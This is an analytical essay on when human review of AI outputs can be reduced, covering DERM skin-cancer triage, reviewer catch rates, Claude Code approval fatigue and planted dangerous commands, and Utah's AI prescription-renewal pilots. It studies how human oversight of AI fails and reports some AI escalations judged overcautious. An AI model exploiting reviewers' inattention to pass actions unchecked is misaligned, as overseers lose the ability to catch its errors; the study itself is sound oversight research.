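Thomas and colleagues concluded that there was enough evidence to remove the second read for low-risk lesions. No cancers were found among 1,783 discharges. If second readers overturned every discharge of a cancer that they reviewed, the upper bound on the rate of cancer among such discharges is 0.17%, or about one in 600.

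In a commentary on the paper under the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) doubted that the data were complete. DERM had assessed only 75% of the 14,500 patients, and the paper did not break down the reasons for leaving out the rest. After the switch to version B, recorded cancers fell from 15.9% of cases to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software doesn't change how many patients have cancer, so Anderson and colleagues suggested that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

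Missing diagnoses alone may not explain why second readers found no cancers among version B's discharges. At version A's rate, they would have found about 14. If half of all diagnoses were missing, they would still have found about seven, and the probability of finding none would be about one in 1,000. Missing diagnoses could explain the result only if they were concentrated among the overturned cases, which is quite possible because doctors had less reason to hurry those patients to a biopsy.

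Later results are less favourable than version B's zero missed cancers. McLauchlan and colleagues, all of whom had ties to Skin Analytics, analysed 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. Of the lesions in which DERM had ruled out skin cancer, 99.5% were free of it, so about one in 200 was a cancer. That is three times the upper bound calculated from version B's results, although one figure counts lesions and the other counts patients. It is still an impressive result for software that works from photographs. A 2024 study for NHS England, described by Stanciuc (2026) in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma face to face were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM.

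### What the second read costs

The four-site evaluation compared DERM with face-to-face appointments. It estimated that each £1 spent in hospital services returned £1.70 with the second read, and that this could rise to £2.00 without it. In a community service, the return was £1.10 with the second read and could fall to £1.00 without it. In the evaluation's other economic model, removing the second read slightly improved both costs and health, but NIHR ARC KSS called that analysis broadly inconclusive. Ordinary teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess photographs without DERM, had an estimated return of £2.50, though the data came disproportionately from the best services.

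NICE lists DERM at £30 per referral and a second read by the company's dermatologist at another £17. The evaluation's roughly 2,090 second reads would therefore cost about £35,500, or £5,100 for each of the seven cancers, not counting the hospital's time on the 754 overturned cases. The same calculation for Earnshaw and colleagues' 311 cases gives about £1,300 per cancer. The second read's value for money therefore depends heavily on how many cancers DERM misses at a particular hospital.

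Skin Analytics argues that dropping the second read would save doctors' time. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments. But saving appointments may not shorten waits. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) found no consistent fall in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis after 24 NHS trusts introduced AI triage software.

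### What "local confidence" could mean

NICE conditionally recommended DERM in May 2025, for three years while Skin Analytics gathers more evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read. A hospital can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices for DERM". NHS England does not specify a number of cases, an error rate or a period for establishing that confidence. NICE suggests a second read for "an agreed number of interactions" but does not specify the number.

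Skin Analytics takes "implementation practices" to mean that staff can capture good images and apply the rules about which lesions DERM may assess, and maintains that the software's performance is not in question. There is a sound statistical reason for judging accuracy nationally. Thomas and colleagues proposed dropping the second read once DERM had met its sensitivity targets, including 95% for melanoma, for at least six months at two or more sites. Version B caught all 18 melanomas in West Suffolk and all 58 in Birmingham, but its true sensitivity could have been as low as 82% in West Suffolk and 94% in Birmingham. Only the two sites together had enough melanomas to put that lower limit just above the target.

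Local practice, by contrast, varies and is quick to measure. DERM could not analyse the images of 208 of the 1,230 lesions in the study by Earnshaw and colleagues. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, version A labelled two melanomas beneath the skin's surface as benign, and investigators later decided that staff should not have submitted them. A hospital could reasonably require low rates of unusable images and ineligible lesions before removing the second read.

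A hospital should also count the cancers that second readers find, in case something local is making DERM less accurate. To show that fewer than 1% of DERM's discharges are cancers, it needs about 300 second reads with no cancer found. West Suffolk had 297 with version B in about six months. Earnshaw and colleagues reported four cancers in 311, which gives an upper bound of 2.9%, so by this test their trust should keep the second read for now. The 1% limit is only an illustration, but a hospital that sets no limit in advance could decide it is confident enough because it is short of dermatologists.

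NHS England recommends keeping the second read throughout the three years for patients with black or brown skin. It considers DERM's performance in these groups similar to that in other patients, but the evidence is limited. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, and only one was a confirmed skin cancer. A good overall result is weak evidence of how DERM performs in so small a group. Keeping the second read adds little work, because Skin Analytics estimates that these patients make up 2–4% of the total.

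In the four-site evaluation, staff and patients found the second read reassuring, and some staff did not want to lose it at that stage. Walton and colleagues found "substantial resistance" among patients and clinicians to using AI without any assessment by a dermatologist. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,300 people in which avoiding missed cancers mattered most to everyone, and even more to GPs than to patients or the public. Reassurance alone is weak evidence that a check works. Earnshaw and colleagues have a stronger objection because they can point to four patients whose cancers the check caught.

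Hospitals are going ahead with discharge without a dermatologist. Chelsea and Westminster, one of the trusts in the four-site evaluation, launched it at West Middlesex University Hospital in July 2025. In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that DERM would go live in all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region. Stanciuc reports that DERM can discharge patients with harmless lesions in these trusts without a dermatologist seeing them.

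Removing the second read also removes the main source of evidence about missed cancers. McLauchlan and colleagues could estimate how often DERM wrongly ruled out cancer partly because a dermatologist had reviewed every lesion in the study. In March 2026 NICE updated its plan and asked for data from services with human review as well as autonomous ones.

A random sample would preserve some of that evidence. If DERM discharged 3,500 of a trust's 10,000 yearly referrals, a second read of a random 10% of those cases would cost about £6,000 and, at the rate found in the four-site evaluation, would find about one cancer a year. One trust would learn little from that, but eighteen trusts of that size would together find about 21, enough to notice if the rate doubled.

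## Whether reviewers notice errors

A reviewer can know the travel policy perfectly and still approve a wrong claim because they missed the mistake. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer notices an error in an output they review, and the false alarm rate is the probability that they mark a correct output as wrong. The examples so far mostly used a catch rate of 70% or higher and no false alarms. In experiments, catch rates range from about 5% to over 90%, depending on the task and conditions.

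Reviewers may miss an error because they rely on the system's answer (automation bias), because their attention fades, or because errors of that kind are rare (the prevalence effect).

### Leaning on the system's answer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. In fact the researchers had prepared its suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

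| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors gave the right diagnosis as their first choice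 in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose suggestions contained no planted errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop in accuracy among those who did was probably larger.

Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap comes from right advice helping people. A comparison with unaided performance is more telling. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. The review adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help. An expense reviewer who has the system's verdict but not the receipts would have trouble checking it independently.

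### Errors too rare to notice

Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong. Only one expense claim in 50 is wrong, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

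The effect also appears among experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, at about 1% of cases instead of the usual 0.3%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

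The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), as expected, though that difference could be due to chance. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and dismiss doubtful cases more readily.

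Serious errors are rarer still, occurring in 0.1% of the expense system's claims. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If reviewers caught only 27% of serious errors, the company would need about 11,100 checks that found no serious error, instead of 3,000, to show that the rate was below 0.1%. At 200 checks a week, that would take just over a year. Reading a claim against a written policy differs from scanning an image, so the game results suggest that reviewers could miss many serious errors but don't predict how many.

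As a system improves during a staged release, its errors become rarer, and because of the prevalence effect, reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. If they do, the improvement they record will be larger than the real one.

### Fading attention

Early research on attention had people watch for brief signals that they could not go back to if their minds drifted. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. An expense claim does too, so lapses in attention should do less harm in both cases, but people still approve things they have barely read.

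A test with programmers produced the lowest catch rates of any experiment described here. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks the user in manual mode to approve commands before it runs them. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

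Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been people who click quickly. The catch rate was only 17% early on, so long sessions can't explain most of the failure. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user would.

Reviewers may miss rare errors partly because their attention fades. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted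 for most of the prevalence effect. The study relied on self-reports, and the researchers could not control whose minds wandered. Still, a long run of correct claims is dull, and this very likely affects reviewers.

Daydreaming participants also took longer on displays without a target. A manager who uses reading times to check that reviewers are careful could therefore mistake inattention for thoroughness.

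### Approval habits with coding agents

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate. A high approval rate is not evidence of inattention by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. It is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose 1% of commands were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of them, the rate in the test. Those refusals would account for only 0.14 percentage points of the 3% that users refuse, so the approval rate would barely change if every dangerous command disappeared.

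Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users interrupt the agent more often as well, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

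Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than neglect, with experienced users watching and intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. There is a reasonable case for this, since most coding mistakes can be undone. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Users also seem to concentrate on the decisions that matter more to them, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

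But more interruptions don't prove that users are watching for danger. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier. And interrupting is too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

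Having users watch and interrupt instead of giving approvals is therefore sensible for work that people can inspect and reverse, particularly since approvals seem to have caught so little. It is much harder to defend for irreversible actions. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for users who watch and interrupt, which is needed to compare the two methods.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default for many users. The check had blocked 89% of the same planted commands. Anthropic's argument for less human review differs from the one Recidiviz and others use because it depends on the reviewers' poor performance as well as the system's good performance. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

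### How missed errors distort the error rate

Let p be the true error rate, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Reviewers mark a share d of the wrong outputs and a share f of the correct ones, so the error rate they record is:

**Observed rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f**

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which works for a human reviewer as it does for an automated judge:

**p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (d − f)**

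Suppose 2% of expense claims are wrong and reviewers mark 1% of correct claims as wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of the wrong claims, the observed error rate is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.4%. If they tire and catch only 40%, the observed rate drops to 1.8%, although the system has not changed. The table compares this drop with a real improvement, using averages for 200 checked claims.

| | Wrong claims | Wrong claims marked | Correct claims marked | Observed rate |
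|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers, original system | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4% |
| Tired reviewers, original system | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8% |
| Alert reviewers, improved system | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8% |

The review records look the same whether the reviewers are tired or the system has improved. A company that still assumed a 70% catch rate would calculate a true error rate of 1.1% in both cases, which is correct only if the system improved. If it then reduced review, it could be doing so only because tired reviewers had missed more errors.

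Having a second person check every marked claim removes most false alarms, but it also makes a fall in the catch rate look more like an improvement in the system. With no false alarms, the same fall in the catch rate lowers the observed error rate from 1.4% to 0.8%. The company therefore has to measure the catch rate directly.

### Planting errors with known answers

The most direct way to measure whether reviewers notice errors is to plant wrong outputs among the real ones and count how many the reviewers mark. Evans and colleagues proposed turning their method into a routine audit for this reason. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. Planting correct outputs can measure false alarms in the same way.

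A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 46% to 88%. An observed error rate of 2.4% could then mean a true rate from 1.6% to 3.1%, before allowing for chance in the sample of real claims. If reviewers catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 1.8–2.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 40%, the company would need about 40 planted errors before the fall and 40 after it. At ten a week, that takes four weeks on each side.

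Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the company plants only absurd claims, such as a £9,000 lunch, it will only measure how well reviewers spot obvious errors. Past mistakes that customers, auditors or appeals uncovered are better examples to plant, though they leave out kinds of error that nobody has found. The company must also stop planted claims from reaching payroll. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and numbers and block the planted cases from official reports, which they found challenging.

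Planting errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback to a block of 250 real ones. Some students saw the extra displays in a single burst, and half of these contained a T. The others saw them scattered throughout the block, and all of these contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

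The benefit is narrow, however. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both a T and an O, planting one letter more often mainly helped students find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that students had learned from the planted targets where to look, but did not search more of the display. A company that plants forged invoices might therefore help its reviewers find forged invoices but not wrongful refusals.

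Planting errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Adding ten planted errors to 200 real claims raises the share of wrong claims from 2% to nearly 7%, which may keep reviewers more alert. If so, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

### Blind decisions, workload and second readers

Reviewers could also decide each claim before they see the system's answer, which would remove the kind of suggestion that misled the radiologists. Suppose they get 97% of claims right this way, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Among 200 claims a week, they would disagree with nearly all of the system's four errors and about six of its correct decisions. Someone would have to settle these roughly ten disagreements, and each check would take as long as deciding the claim by hand. That is a reasonable amount of work for a small random sample.

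The company should keep the blind verdict on record even if the reviewer later changes their mind. Becker and colleagues review two laboratory experiments that give a reason for caution about such changes. In one, people had to pick the item most like the target in every display instead of saying whether a target was present, and the prevalence effect vanished. In the other, people picked an item and then decided whether it was a target, and the effect returned at that second step. Neither experiment involved AI advice, so they support blind decisions only indirectly, but a reviewer who reconsiders after seeing the system's answer faces a similar yes-or-no choice.

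Workload limits have less evidence behind them than one might expect. A reviewer with a minute per claim can't do the job, but more time doesn't guarantee a better search. Neither making people wait before answering nor showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at eliminated the prevalence effect. In Anthropic's test, reviewers would still have let through more than four in five of the dangerous commands if every session had ended before the fiftieth request. Rotating reviewers between tasks makes sense if boredom causes lapses, as the findings of Dewis and colleagues imply, but their experiment did not test rotation.

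Mixing flagged claims with unflagged ones may help reviewers notice errors more than rest does. Suppose an automated judge flags 130 claims, 32 of which are wrong, and the company adds a random 70 that the judge passed. About 16% of the combined 200 would be wrong, so reviewers who don't know which claims the judge flagged would meet errors often enough to keep looking for them. They would probably miss more errors in the 70 if they read those separately, because nearly all of them are correct.

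Some laboratory studies found that double reading, in which two people check the same output, reduced the prevalence effect, and others did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved detection no more than double screening did, so a company that already pays for two readers may gain little from planting cases. If each reader catches 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. In practice they will catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone.

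Double reading also halves the number of claims that can be checked in the same time. With time for 200 readings a week, single readers would catch an average of 2.8 errors among 200 claims, while pairs would catch 1.8 among 100. A company that wants to find as many errors as possible should therefore use single readers, unless the claims are serious enough to justify a second reading.

A blind second reading of a small sample can still check the catch rate. If the second reader finds 30 real errors and the first reader marked 21 of them, the first reader's catch rate is about 70%. This estimate will be too high if both readers tend to overlook the same errors, as happened with the cervical smears. Planted errors avoid this problem because a miss is counted even when every reader makes it.

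## Reducing review after a fixed number of cases

A relaxation rule is a condition, set in advance, for reducing review. The simplest kind fixes the number of outputs to check and the number of errors to tolerate. For example, the expense company might check 200 random claims and move from full review to reviewing a sample if no more than four are wrong.

### The chance of passing

Under such a rule, the company can make two mistakes: it can pass a bad system or hold back a good one. The chance of each depends on the system's true error rate, p. If the rule requires n checks and allows at most c errors, then:

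**Chance of passing = the sum, from k = 0 to k = c, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)**

Statisticians plot this chance against p and call the result the operating characteristic curve. Ideally, the curve stays near 100% for every error rate the company would accept and falls steeply at higher rates.

Suppose the company would accept a system that gets 2% of claims wrong but not one that gets 4% wrong.

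| Rule | Chance that the 2% system passes | Chance that the 4% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 errors in 200 claims | 63% | 10% |
| At most 2 errors in 200 claims | 24% | 1% |
| At most 28 errors in 1,000 claims | 97% | 3% |

If the company allows two errors instead of four, it almost never passes the bad system, but it holds back the good one about three times in four. To make both mistakes less likely, the company has to check more claims.

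The figures in the table are correct only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch 70% of errors, a system that gets 4% of cases wrong appears to get 2.8% wrong, and its chance of passing the first rule rises from 10% to 34%.

Some rules set a number of cases but no limit on errors. Every system that completes that many cases passes, so the curve for these rules is flat at 100%.

### Doctronic's first 250 patients

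Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a regulator to temporarily relax particular state rules for one company so it can test an AI product. Doctronic, a health technology company, signed such an agreement in October 2025 and began using AI to renew prescriptions in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. If it judges a renewal appropriate, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It must escalate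 complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and it may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives a prescription | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
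| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement sets the number of patients physicians must review. It calls these measurements benchmarks but gives no pass mark for any of them, such as a maximum rate of disagreement. Officials can still end the pilot at any time, and they receive monthly reports that must give agreement rates separately for approvals and denials. But nobody can draw the curve for this rule, because it depends on the officials' judgement.

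Press accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then 10% of later ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes a 10% sample in the second phase. Under the agreement, physicians review all 1,000 patients' renewals in the second phase, and sampling begins only in the third.

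Fortune's phrase "per category" matches a later amendment. The original threshold for the second phase was 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now becomes eligible after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the move needs the state's approval.

The amendment is a clear improvement for the less common drugs. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, only about ten of the first 250 prescriptions would be for them. Ten blood thinner renewals without an error would leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate for those drugs, while 250 without an error would lower it to 1.2%.

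It also gives the company more chances to pass by luck. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. Suppose each class is a group, the state allows up to four disagreements in 250 cases, and the true disagreement rate in every group is 4%. Each group would have about a 3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the nine passed would be 22%. The state would therefore need a stricter limit for each group to keep the overall chance of a wrong decision low.

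The switch from patients to prescriptions also matters because 250 prescriptions can provide less evidence than 250 patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients quickly return for a second or third prescription. If the AI has missed a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake in several renewals.

### Legion Health's pass marks

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers a narrower set of drugs and does have numerical limits. Legion's AI renews maintenance psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

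The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. It requires more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which physicians review after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. Review then moves to monthly random sampling.

Five disagreements in 250 would be exactly 98% agreement, so Legion can have at most four. In the second stage, it can have at most nine in 1,000. If all requests count and disagreements are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 3.6% for four in 250 and about 1.6% for nine in 1,000. Passing therefore doesn't establish, at that confidence level, that true agreement exceeds 98% or 99%.

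| True disagreement rate | Passes the 250-request gate | Passes the 1,000-request gate | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 3% | Almost never | Almost never |

The first gate usually stops a system with a 4% disagreement rate, but stops one with a 2% rate only about half the time. The second gate is much stricter, and a system that physicians would dispute only 1% of the time fails it more often than not. To be fairly sure of passing both gates, Legion needs a true disagreement rate of about 0.5%.

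Because of the order of the gates, a system with 2% disagreement has a 44% chance of reaching the second stage, where its prescriptions take effect before a physician reads them. It would almost certainly fail there, but if the state waited for all 1,000 reviews, patients would already have received about 20 decisions that a physician disputed. Failure becomes certain at the tenth disagreement, which would occur after about 500 requests on average. The state could halve the number of disputed decisions by stopping the stage at that point.

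A company that fails should not be able to keep trying with the same system. A system with 2% disagreement would have an 82% chance of passing the first gate at least once in three independent attempts. If the company has changed the system, a new test is reasonable, but the old results should not count towards it.

The evidence also depends on which requests count. In Doctronic's early results, the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of requests. If the same share held for Legion and the state compared only those cases, 250 requests would produce 180 comparisons. Legion could then have at most three disagreements, and the upper bound would rise to just over 4%.

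Neither gate can rule out rare, dangerous mistakes. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among all 1,250 requests, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.24%, or 48 in 20,000 renewals.

### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

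The next table converts these percentages into numbers per 100 requests.

| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | 66 | 6, wanted more information |
| Escalated to a physician | 28 | 19 | 9, thought this overcautious |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15 |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%, but the two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and may delay the medicine, whereas an unjustified renewal could leave a patient taking a drug that has become harmful. The state was right to report them separately, and a pass mark should also distinguish between them.

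Doctronic also had a second physician review each case in which the first asked for more information. It reports that at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Since 91% had already passed the first review, the second physician must have found the renewal appropriate in about two-thirds of the remaining cases.

The second physician saw only disputed cases, so the figure could only rise, and settling those cases by coin toss would have raised it to 95.5%. The rise to 97% is reasonable evidence that many requests for more information were matters of judgement, but it doesn't show that 97% of the renewals were correct.

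The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare. If it contained 100 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate from 84% to 96%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know about it either, and might agree with the AI's recommendation for that reason.

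Other early evidence is mildly reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published framework to rate the potential harm in each disagreement, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

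These results support continuing with full review, but they are weak grounds for removing it. If the second phase covered 1,000 AI-approved renewals and the 3% rate held, about 30 prescriptions would go out that neither of two physicians would have approved on the available information. Many might be harmless, since missing information doesn't make a drug dangerous, but a physician would review them only after they had gone out.

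The results also raise a doubt about Legion's targets. A system with 9% disagreement would pass Legion's first gate about once in a million attempts, and one with 3% disagreement would pass 13% of the time. Legion's narrower list may be easier to agree on. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If psychiatric prescribers differ that much among themselves, another careful physician would also fail Legion's test.

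Doctronic has a commercial reason to reduce unnecessary escalations. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. The state has said it isn't in a hurry for this. A system tuned this way would start approving borderline cases that it now escalates, so its agreement rate would probably be lower than the one measured on today's renewals.

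### The medical objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The board argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer benefit from the drug. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that members had in effect been told they had no say.

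The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. The department therefore considered the pilot to be already operating at the normal standard of care. It promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase, and invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates.

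This is a good defence of the first phase, provided the physicians review carefully. It is a much weaker defence of the second, which worried the board more, because the reply doesn't define consistent safety. The board could see an agreement rate of 91% or 97% and still not know whether the state counted it as a pass.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension. It objected that in such pilots physicians review an initial subset and then review only occasionally. It also warned that busy physicians might rubber-stamp the AI's conclusions, and said that much of the published evidence came from simulations or from the companies.

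Doctronic's proposal illustrates the complaint about evidence. It relies on a study, co-written by both co-founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from long-term prescribing, and physicians in the live pilot agreed with the AI less often. The pilot results also count somewhat against the fear of rubber-stamping, because physicians questioned 9% of renewals. They don't show what share of unsuitable renewals physicians catch, which the state could measure by planting some among the cases under review.

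In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe for independent use. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies that also looked for missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on different groups of patients. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until such evidence existed.

The College's objection is stronger than the state's observation that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, because two physicians who see the same incomplete record can agree and both be wrong. Following patients afterwards, or giving some reviewers the full medical record, would test directly whether this happens.

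### What the state changed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to part of the objection about missing records in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). The memorandum acknowledges that a dispensing record lacks information a full health record may contain, such as laboratory results, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It also concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease care, which is what the pilot covers.

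The memorandum nevertheless recommends against requiring access to a full record. Doctronic would have to encourage patients either to share their records or to accept a free remote appointment, but patients could decline both and give a reason. The state mainly argues that ordinary practice often falls short of the stricter standard too. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. A requirement could also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

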